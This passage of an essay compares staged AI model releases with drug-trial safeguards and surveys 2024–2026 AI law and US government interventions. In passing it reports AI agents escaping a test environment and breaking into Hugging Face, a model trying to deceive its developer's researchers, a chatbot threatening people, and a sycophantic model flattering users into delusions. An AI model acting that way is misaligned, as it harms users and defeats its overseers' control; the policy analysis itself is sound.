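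The commission recognised that doctors must learn what is harmful in order to avoid it, and that learning this may expose somebody to harm. It counted benefits to society in a trial's favour, but gave special weight to the risks and benefits for participants. Under the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), an international statement of principles for medical research, the search for knowledge can never take precedence over participants' rights and interests. In the clinic with ten patients, trying the new remedy on the first patient raises the expected number of cures from 6 to 7.7. Under either document, that gain would not justify trying the remedy without the patient's agreement.

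It is less clear that a model release is research. The Belmont commission distinguished practice, which aims solely to help an individual patient, from research, which tests a hypothesis and adds to general knowledge. It wanted independent review of any activity with an element of research. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 arguably had such an element, since the company wanted to find out whether its safeguards obstructed honest users. But a developer could reply that it was serving customers, and that findings it keeps to itself are not general knowledge. The commission also declined to make policy for social experiments because it thought their problems might differ from those of medicine. Its principles therefore apply to AI releases only by analogy, and the analogy is better for some safeguards than for others.

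### How a drug reaches the public

A drug company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. According to Drug Discovery and Development, in the United States it must then submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days before starting a human trial. The agency can put the trial on hold, and a research ethics committee also reviews the plan.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and is mainly meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests the drug on up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 usually compares it with an existing treatment or a placebo in several hundred to a few thousand patients. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, which is how American officials discovered the harm from the first rotavirus vaccine.

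In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. An independent monitoring board sees the results as they accumulate and recommends ending the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. The board relies partly on stopping rules, which are conditions set in advance for pausing or ending the trial.

The Belmont commission divided informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers should tell people the purpose, the risks, the alternatives and their right to leave, and check that they understand. The commission suggested giving as much information as a "reasonable volunteer" would want, knowing that the procedure is unnecessary for their own care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it. Researchers may withhold some details if disclosure would ruin the study, but only if the undisclosed risks are minimal,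 and never to win people's cooperation.

The commission warned that it is unfair to choose research subjects because they are easy to find or manipulate. In the nineteenth century, poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burden of research while private patients got most of the benefit. The commission therefore wanted researchers to recruit adults before children, and less burdened groups before more burdened ones. The 2024 Declaration adds that leaving vulnerable people out of research can also harm them, because nobody then learns how a treatment affects them. Researchers should therefore weigh the harms of excluding them against the harms of including them.

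### Equipoise

Equipoise is uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. While it lasts, a doctor can assign patients to treatments at random without knowingly giving anyone the worse one. The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the expert community as a whole should be uncertain, so a doctor with a mild preference can still take part. Once the results clearly favour one treatment, equipoise is over and the trial should stop.

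This reasoning works for a trial that compares two treatments in sick people, but not for a first-in-human trial in healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit from the drug and would be safer without it. The case for such a trial has to rest on low risk, the value of the knowledge and the volunteers' free consent.

A trial of a new model against an old one can be in equipoise for its users if informed people disagree about which would serve them better. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o might have met this condition when it began. Bystanders are more like healthy volunteers, since they have nothing to gain from either version. But a woman whose photograph Grok altered, unlike a healthy volunteer, had not agreed to take part.

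### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006 eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. The German company TeGenero had developed the drug, and a contractor, Parexel, ran the trial at a London hospital. Two men received a placebo and six received the drug, at 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, calculates that this was 1/500 of the dose that had seemed safe in animals.

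The staff gave the infusions ten minutes apart. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after each man's infusion. Within 12 to 16 hours all six men were critically ill, with failing kidneys and damaged lungs, because the drug had set off a cytokine storm, a flood of the chemical signals that drive inflammation. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days. All six survived, but some had permanent injuries, according to *Living in LALA land*.

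The British regulator found no fault in the drug's manufacture and attributed the reaction to an unexpected biological effect. But Attarwala points out that TeGenero's own briefing document had mentioned the possibility of a cytokine storm. Monkeys given the drug had also shown a moderate rise in some of the same signals.

The eight infusions started ten minutes apart, so the last man's began about 70 minutes after the first man's. According to Attarwala, the first man was already unwell by then. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported that an expert group under Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose in trials of this type to one person, then waiting long enough for a reaction to appear before dosing anyone else. In London, waiting two hours after the first man to receive the drug would have spared the other five. He would have been just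 as ill, so the rule limits how many people are harmed but does not protect the first person dosed.

### The BIA 10-2474 trial

Ten years later, a trial in the French city of Rennes followed this advice only once. The Portuguese company Bial was developing BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme in the nervous system, and the contractor Biotrial tested it on healthy volunteers in groups of eight, six of whom received the drug. Bird, Bailey and colleagues, in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, compare the approved plan with what happened. (This is Sheila Bird, a medical statistician.)

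Biotrial first gave single doses, rising from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. In the lowest-dose group, one volunteer received the drug and another a placebo 24 hours before the rest. In every later group, volunteers received their doses ten minutes apart, as in London. Biotrial then gave new groups 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg a day for ten days. Two volunteers on 10 mg had blurred vision, but a safety committee from the two companies judged this unrelated to the drug.

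The next group started on 50 mg a day on 6 January 2016. The approved plan had not mentioned a 50 mg dose, and the 20 mg group had finished only 18 days earlier, which did not give the companies enough time to analyse how that group's bodies had processed the drug. On the fifth day, one man developed a severe headache and blurred vision and was in hospital by evening. At about eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the other volunteers their sixth dose. The first man fell into a coma later that morning and died on 17 January. Four more volunteers became ill and went into hospital, and a fifth went in as a precaution.

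The plan had stopping rules, but they were only guidelines. One advised against raising the dose if four or more people in a group had the same kind of severe reaction to the drug. The others required problems in at least six people, which was everyone in the group who was taking the drug. Three of the six could therefore have had severe reactions without triggering any rule.

A committee for the French medicines agency concluded that the molecule itself was most likely involved, and that the mechanism went beyond the drug's intended effect (ANSM's *“FAAH inhibitors” CSST Summary of conclusions* (2016)). The accident prompted European regulators to revise their rules, according to the law firm VBB's *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation* (2017). For early trials, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) now recommends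 that one person receive the drug before the others in every group, including groups on repeated doses. In trials on healthy volunteers, dosing should stop after one serious reaction that is at least possibly due to the drug, or after two severe but less dangerous ones in the same group.

These rules might not have saved everyone in Rennes. The symptoms began on the fifth day, so a one-day gap between volunteers would have revealed nothing. The others had already taken five doses by the evening of 10 January, so stopping then would have spared them only the sixth.

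Slower harms are even harder to catch. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and initial examination showed no sign of liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a longer trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail, and the researchers stopped the drug for everybody. Seven more patients then developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they had transplants.

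### The same safeguards in a model release

The right-hand column of this table gives judgements based on the releases described so far.

| Safeguard in a drug trial | Nearest counterpart in a staged release | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Red-teaming, replayed conversations, use by employees | Well, for faults that appear in a model's answers or actions |
| Phases of growing size | Preview, paid plans, general release | Well, if the developer chooses sizes for what they can reveal |
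| Independent ethics review | Outside testers, but rarely anyone with power to refuse | Well for large changes, poorly for weekly updates |
| Informed consent | Warnings and terms of service | Partly for users, not at all for bystanders |
| Fair selection | Developer's choice of partners or subscribers | Well, but developers have little reason to adopt it |
| One person before the rest | A very small first stage | Only for faults that affect nearly everyone quickly |
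| Independent monitoring board | The developer's own staff | Well, if the board can see the logs |
| Stopping rules | Thresholds for tests before release, none for injuries after it | Well, with changes for large groups |
| Surveillance after approval | Logs, complaints, journalists and researchers | Partly, because many harms go unreported |

Giving a model to one person first would achieve little. TGN1412 injured everyone who received it, so a single volunteer would have been enough to expose the danger, but a fault that injures one user in 100,000 will almost certainly not affect the first user. A small first group could still reveal faults that most users would notice. If OpenAI had given the April 2025 version of GPT-4o to a few hundred volunteers for a weekend and asked them to write down their opinions of it, some would probably have mentioned the flattery.

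Gradually raising the dose is more useful. Drug researchers start with an amount they expect to have little effect and increase it after checking each group. For a chatbot, the dose might be the length of a conversation or the hours of use in a day, and for an agent it might be the number of actions it can take without asking. Microsoft limited the dose when it capped the length of Bing's conversations, but only after the chatbot had threatened people. Anthropic set some limits in advance for Claude for Chrome, such as blocking financial sites. A developer could start with a small group and limits like these, then relax the limits one at a time, which would also make it easier to tell which change had caused a problem.

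The European timing rules would transfer with little change. Before a trial moves to the next group, somebody must review the results from the last one. A company can plan to extend that review if worrying data emerge, but it needs the regulators' approval to shorten it. A developer that promised wider access "in the coming weeks" could instead publish a minimum time for each stage and the results required to move on. The European Medicines Agency also tells companies to look at the most heavily exposed individual in each group and not just the average, whereas OpenAI relied on averages in its A/B test of GPT-4o.

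Stopping rules need more adaptation. A drug trial in eight healthy people can reasonably stop after one serious reaction, such as a coma, because that is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The same rule would shut down ChatGPT every day, because many of its 800 million weekly users fall seriously ill for unrelated reasons. A developer could use the strict rule for a small preview. Anthropic, for example, could have promised to pause the Claude for Chrome pilot if any of its 1,000 testers lost money or data to an attack. For a large release, it would make more sense to compare groups, and to pause if people on the new model reported serious harm twice as often as similar people on the old one.

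Someone outside the company should apply the rule. In Rennes, the companies' own committee decided that the blurred vision was unrelated to the drug, and OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts. In both cases, companies were interpreting ambiguous warnings about their own products. Sheila Bird and colleagues note that safety committees for phase 1 trials, unlike those for later trials, need no independent members, so AI developers who used an outsider would be following the stricter practice of later trials.

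### The case for lighter rules

There are good reasons to regulate chatbots less strictly than experimental antibodies. Someone who dislikes a new model can stop using it, while the men in London could not remove TGN1412 from their blood. Most users also benefit immediately. The usual risk to them is a wrong answer or a wasted afternoon, and requiring signed consent for such small risks would teach people to sign without reading.

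Review can do harm by delaying a release. If an ethics committee had taken two months to review GPT-5, people in distress would have spent two more months talking to GPT-4o, which handled such conversations worse.

The best argument of this kind is that the alternative to an experiment is often an untested change for everybody. *Terracotta*, a paper on research in schools, points out that a teacher who tries a new method on a whole class is running an uncontrolled experiment. If developers needed consent to try a model on 1% of users but not to launch it for all of them, they would have an incentive to skip the trial.

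The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues found that public opinion leans the same way. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety steps when inserting a catheter. Some participants read that the director would print the steps on every doctor's badge, others that the director would put up posters, and others that the director would randomly assign patients to one of the two methods and then adopt whichever saved more lives. People often approved of either method for everyone but disapproved of the experiment. According to MindBlog's *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them untested* (2019), the pattern held across 16 studies on nine topics, with 5,873 participants from three populations.

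Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed the analysis. Their own research had suggested that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst option. Suppose 20% of people object to badges and a different 20% object to posters. Each policy then has 80% approval, but 40% of people have a reason to object to an experiment that includes both, even if they have nothing against experiments. When they corrected for a statistical problem in the original paper, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested.

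To settle the question, researchers had to ask the same people about both policies and the experiment comparing them. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did so in five preregistered studies with 1,955 participants, reported in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*. Participants often disapproved of the experiment even when they approved of both policies. This is good evidence that the aversion exists, though it comes from reactions to short written scenarios.

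In her 2019 slides *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer argues from these results that organisations like hospitals and businesses often have an ethical duty to experiment, because only they can find out what their policies do. She told Nautilus in *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* that without experiments, decisions rest on the intuitions of "people who happen to become CEO of a company".

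This argument is convincing for most updates to most models. A developer that is changing a product anyway should try the change on a few people first, and should not need a committee's permission to do so. But Meyer's studies concern pairs of policies that people find acceptable, such as badges and posters. People may not find a new model with unknown faults acceptable, and the developer can keep the old model while it runs more tests on the new one without users.

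Review need not be slow, either. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview 42 days before outside organisations got it, long enough for a 30-day review like the American one for new drugs. Under the European guideline, companies should also match their precautions to the uncertainty and the possible harm. A developer could likewise reserve outside review for large changes, such as letting a model act inside a web browser.

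### Where consent is weak

Early users' freedom to leave is a good defence of a release only if they understand the risk and are able to leave. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication Research and Practice* notes that online platforms seldom ask users' permission before an A/B test or tell them about it afterwards. It describes the risk as usually minimal, because most such tests compare messages or layouts, but calls for more care with sensitive subjects and manipulative designs, both of which a test of a chatbot's personality could involve.

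A developer can't describe unknown harms on a consent form, but it can tell people how much it doesn't know. For instance, it can disclose that only 300 people have used the model, none for longer than six weeks, and that it has not studied the model's effects on mental health. The Claude for Chrome pilot came fairly close to this standard. Anthropic told its testers what the main danger was, how often its test attacks still succeeded and which uses to avoid. OpenAI did not properly announce the GPT-4o update, so its first users had no disclosure to consent to.

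Children cannot give full consent. The Belmont Report says that someone who understands a child's situation should give permission, have the chance to watch the research as it proceeds, and be able to withdraw the child. Parents can do none of this if they don't know that their child is using a new model. A developer could release the model to adults first, then to a small group of teenagers whose parents have agreed, and follow those teenagers for months.

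Dependence weakens consent more gradually. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company can close the window but may find it very hard to. Illness can also take away a person's ability to judge. The Belmont commission thought researchers should reassess this ability from time to time, which makes sense for a product people use every day. A man who understood the warnings in January may believe by March that he is living in a simulation. Employers can put pressure on people too, since an employee whose company adopts a new model may have to use it or find another job.

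Bystanders give no consent. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed a substitute for cases where nobody can identify everyone at risk. The organisers would publish the information a rational person would need to decide, and a group with similar interests and exposure would consent on the bystanders' behalf. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, finds this unsatisfactory. If the group must be unanimous, one person can veto a technology that would greatly benefit society. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the minority has consented. For a really new technology, the information a rational person would need may not exist yet.

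### A release as a social experiment

Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to judge its risks and benefits. Introducing it is then a social experiment, whether or not anybody intends one. Van de Poel is responding to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still change it but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting.

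OpenAI defends iterative deployment in much the same way. But van de Poel attaches sixteen conditions, which he derives from four principles of medical ethics:

- **Avoiding harm:** There is no other reasonable way to get the knowledge. The organisers monitor the risks, contain them as far as they reasonably can, and are able and willing to adapt or stop. They increase the scale deliberately, keep the set-up flexible so that society does not become locked in, and avoid experiments that would undermine its resilience.
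- **Doing good:** It is reasonable to expect social benefits, and it is clear who is responsible for running, evaluating and stopping the experiment.
- **Respecting autonomy:** The people affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body has approved it.
- **Justice:** The organisers leave vulnerable people out, give them extra protection or make sure that they particularly benefit. They distribute the risks and benefits fairly. Harm is reversible or, failing that, the people harmed receive compensation.

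The condition that the knowledge can't be obtained another way is the hardest for AI developers to meet. Grok's release on X fails it, because a tester could have discovered in minutes that the chatbot would undress people in photographs. The GPT-4o update probably fails too, since Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy three years earlier. The long agent tasks that revealed new misbehaviour at OpenAI and Anthropic come closer to passing, because the companies' existing tests had missed it. But the knowledge came from employees, so it did not justify exposing customers.

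A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop the experiment. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies van de Poel's approach to biofuels, treats being able to stop or adjust as part of what "experiment" implies. A developer can stop or adjust a hosted preview, but containment is still difficult, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

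The framework's main weakness is that several conditions depend on what is "reasonable", so a developer that judges itself can usually pass. The conditions are also not ranked, so they do not settle whether it is acceptable to limit a preview to large security firms, which contains the risks well but distributes the benefits unequally. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where the condition that people can withdraw is especially hard to meet.

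Approval by a democratically legitimate body would help bystanders most, because it would give them some say without giving each of them a veto. It is also the only condition that a developer cannot meet by improving its own procedures, such as by appointing an ethics board or publishing a stopping rule. Only a government or legislature can approve a risk on behalf of people who have never heard of the product.

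## What limits do laws and governments set?

Governments have the authority to approve a risk on behalf of bystanders, limit the size of a release's first stage, and order a developer to stop, but they seldom use it for AI releases. The rules most like those for medical trials do not cover most product launches, and newer AI laws mainly require developers to publish plans and report serious incidents.

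### American rules on research with people

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules for research on people, requires ethics review and usually informed consent, but it applies only to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for clinical studies of the products it oversees, whoever pays for the studies. A company that uses its own money to test a chatbot on its customers normally falls outside both.

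Even a federally funded release would not always fall under the Common Rule. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a company can argue that it only wanted to improve its own product. The rule also defines a human subject as a living person about whom an investigator obtains information. Someone who receives a phishing message written by an early user doesn't qualify, because nobody is studying that person.

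The FDA's rules depend on what a product is for. An app that claims to treat depression may be a medical device, so a trial of it may need ethics review. A general chatbot that lonely people confide in usually isn't a medical device, although it could do them the same harm.

Maryland applies the Common Rule, the federal standards for research on people, to all such research in the state, whoever funds it, and many universities do the same for their own staff. But a university's rules may not cover its researchers' work with a company. In January 2012 Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts that 689,003 people saw, to learn whether emotions spread online. Researchers with ties to Cornell University worked on the study, but Cornell's review board decided that its rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal that published the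 results later noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o appears to have been in the same legal position.

### Real-world tests under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules for trying unfinished "high-risk" AI systems on people. This category includes AI for hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Article 60 lets a developer test such a system in real conditions before it goes on sale. Under the Act's definition, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, a test that meets the conditions does not count as putting the product on the market. A company could therefore try a recruitment tool on real applicants before meeting all the requirements for selling it.

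RGPD's *Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions* reproduces the original text of the article, whose main conditions are still in force:

- The developer submits a plan to the national authority, covering the people, places and period involved. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision.
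- The test lasts no more than six months. The developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Participants give informed consent, and can leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it. They can also have their personal data deleted.
- The developer protects participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability.
- People can reverse or disregard whatever the AI predicts, recommends or decides.
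- After a serious incident, the developer reports it and fixes the problem immediately. If it can't, it suspends or ends the test.

The condition on reversal goes further than a reversible release, which only stops future harm. However, reversing an unfair rejection does little for a job applicant once the employer has hired somebody else. The time limit caps each person's exposure, but a six-month test cannot reveal a harm that takes nine months to develop.

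Article 61 sets the consent rules, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* gives their text. The developer must explain the test's purpose and expected length, the right to leave, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must also describe any "possible inconvenience" from taking part. The list does not mention risk of injury, which the Belmont commission treated as central to informed consent. A cautious developer would disclose such risks anyway, but the article could have expressly required it.

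In a test of a recruitment tool, the employer is the user, but the participants who must consent presumably include the applicants. Article 61 therefore covers some people who would be bystanders in an ordinary product launch. The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

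Article 60 does not set a maximum number of participants. The developer proposes the population and the authority decides whether to accept it. The size of the first stage therefore depends on how well the authority understands the risks and whether it answers within 30 days.

Most of the releases described so far would not need to meet these requirements. A general-purpose chatbot is not high-risk under the Act unless its developer intends it for one of the listed uses, so OpenAI could run a preview of GPT-5.6 in Europe without obtaining consent under Article 61. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except real-world tests, according to the copy published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. That exemption would arguably cover a security evaluation of an unreleased prototype in a supposedly isolated environment, like the one from which OpenAI's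 agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A developer can also test a product in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a public authority supervises the work and advises on the law. The developer and the authority first agree on a plan, which may include tests on real people. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authority can suspend the testing temporarily or permanently if nobody can adequately reduce a significant risk. Outsiders have usually lacked this power in companies' own staged releases.

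Developers in a sandbox remain liable for damage to third parties, but they are safe from fines under the Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection may matter less than it appears to, because most of the Act's duties begin only when a product goes on the market, after the sandbox stage.

When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what happened and what it learned. The developer can use the report to help show that its product complies with the law, but the public can read it only if the developer and the authority both agree. The authority must publish annual reports or summaries on its sandbox, including incidents and lessons learned. A person who later uses the product may therefore find general lessons but no account of how that product was tested.

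The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed both schemes in July 2026. Each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, a year later than the previous deadline. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may open its own sandbox for products that a company builds on its own model and for AI within very large online platforms. A chatbot like ChatGPT or Grok could then enter a sandbox, but only if its developer chose to.

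The same law extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states set up testing schemes for another group of products, including machinery and aircraft. Those schemes must keep the main safeguards of Article 60, including consent and the right to withdraw.

The 2026 law also postponed the high-risk requirements that make these tests attractive. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Until December 2027, a company can launch a new hiring tool without meeting them, so it has little reason to accept the conditions of an official test.

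### Monitoring and incident reports in Europe

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor how the system performs after it goes on sale, and to keep a written plan for doing so. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template. The monitoring duty could help with harms that emerge slowly, because it continues for the life of the product.

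Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*). Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after learning of it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*). The limit is ten days for a death and two days for the gravest cases, such as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (The Art of Service, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*). The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the European Commission's page for the article.

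One aim of the EU's rules on reporting serious AI incidents is to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). But the reporting deadlines start when the provider learns of an incident, so they do not help the provider discover harms that nobody reports to it.

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers a different chapter of the Act. But that chapter contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so the duties seem to have little practical effect before December 2027.

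The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are already in force. Article 55 covers the most capable ones, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, including with adversarial methods, and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

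Developers can use the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter decide in advance what level of systemic risk they would accept, and commit to withhold or withdraw a model that exceeds it. This commitment is closer to a stopping rule than anything OpenAI announced for its preview of GPT-5.6. But systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so a company could comply without setting a limit on injuries among its first users.

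The code's time limits for reporting resemble those in Article 73. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. A company that had signed the code would have to report even a single suicide in Europe to the AI Office if its chatbot contributed to it. Neither the code nor Article 55 requires consent from early users or limits their number.

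Europe has given some bystanders more direct protection. The 2026 law bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers both systems designed to make such material and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because they lack adequate safeguards. A developer that releases an image generator like Grok's therefore cannot wait for its first users to reveal this misuse before adding protections. Where national law permits, developers can still red-team a model to check whether its safeguards prevent child sexual abuse material. The ban addresses a harm that legislators already understood and does not protect people from harms that are still unknown.

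### Incident laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report describing its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

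Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. There are four kinds of critical incident:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
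- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a dangerous act such as a cyberattack. Most of the harm described so far to early users and bystanders falls below or outside these definitions. The deaths of three ChatGPT users would probably not count, because they were separate cases and nobody had lost control of the model in the usual sense. Grok's sexualised images would not count either. GPT-6.1 Astra's attempts to deceive OpenAI's researchers come closer to the last category, but whether they qualify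 depends on how they happened and what they showed about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows the Californian model but shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Faster reports would help the state respond to an emergency, but they would not reveal smaller or slower harms that developers have no duty to report.

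California keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be candid, but someone deciding whether to join a preview won't learn from the state that an earlier preview went wrong.

### Washington's interventions of June 2026

The US government acted more forcefully in June 2026, but it relied on orders and requests to particular companies. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, an export control directive required Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

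*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably identify foreign nationals among its users in real time. According to Stan, this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

The government acted because of the bypass Amazon's researchers had found, but Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, developers would have to stop releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

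Anthropic's argument about process is sound, even though the company had an obvious interest in ending the suspension. A stopping rule is useful partly because everybody knows it in advance, and Anthropic could not have known what finding would trigger the directive. But a government that has just learned of a possible danger may not have time to write a general rule. It could act first, then publish its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order.

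In the following weeks the government intervened in a second release while it negotiated over the first:

- **24 June:** Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. It would be "approving access customer by customer", as Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports. The request came out of talks with the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology.
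- **26 June:** OpenAI opened the preview. On the same day, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter seen by Fortune (2026). Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, describes the partners as a small group of cyber defenders. Fable 5 remained offline.
- **30 June:** The department lifted its controls on both models, 18 days after it had imposed them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

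OpenAI complied with the request but wrote that this kind of government approval should not become the long-term default. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. Altman wrote that the arrangement "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

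An executive order that President Trump signed the same month had already set up a voluntary framework under which developers can offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The FDA's review before a drug's first human trial is just as long, but drug companies must submit their plans for it.

The preview of GPT-5.6 resembled the two-stage permit proposed by Guerreiro and colleagues, because a public authority restricted the first group of users and wider release came later. But their regulator would set the group's size by comparing what users would reveal with the harm they might suffer. OpenAI's announcement did not give a target number of customers or explain how the government would approve them. Vetting customers one at a time also makes the first group less like the public.

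### Preventing misuse and protecting users

The June interventions were meant to stop dangerous people from using the models. According to Sobhan, the government worried that foreign military or intelligence agencies might misuse them. The directive restricted access by nationality, which has nothing to do with whether a chatbot will give someone harmful advice. It would have blocked a careful Canadian programmer from using Fable 5 but not a vulnerable American.

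The conditions for lifting the controls had the same purpose. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the power to restore the restrictions. A model that flattered users into delusions could meet all three conditions if nobody used it maliciously.

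Preventing misuse protects bystanders, such as the customers of a bank that criminals might attack. It can also inconvenience honest users, as the suspension of Fable 5 and its stricter new filter did. That inconvenience may be justified if it prevents a serious attack. But a government that restricts a release for security reasons has not necessarily checked whether the model is safe for the people who can still use it.

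### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

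Outside auditors could provide some of the independent oversight that staged releases have lacked. An auditor with access to the logs could check how many people had used a model, how many injuries they had reported, and whether staff had overruled a warning from expert testers. Judging a release would be much harder if the company had never written down what result would stop it. How useful the audits are will therefore depend on the standards due in January and whether they cover harm to users as well as security.

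### Utah's acne-prescription pilot

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can design a staged release around the people it affects. On 5 October 2026, the state began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes how a physician's supervision loosens in three stages:

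1. For the first 100 patients, the physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
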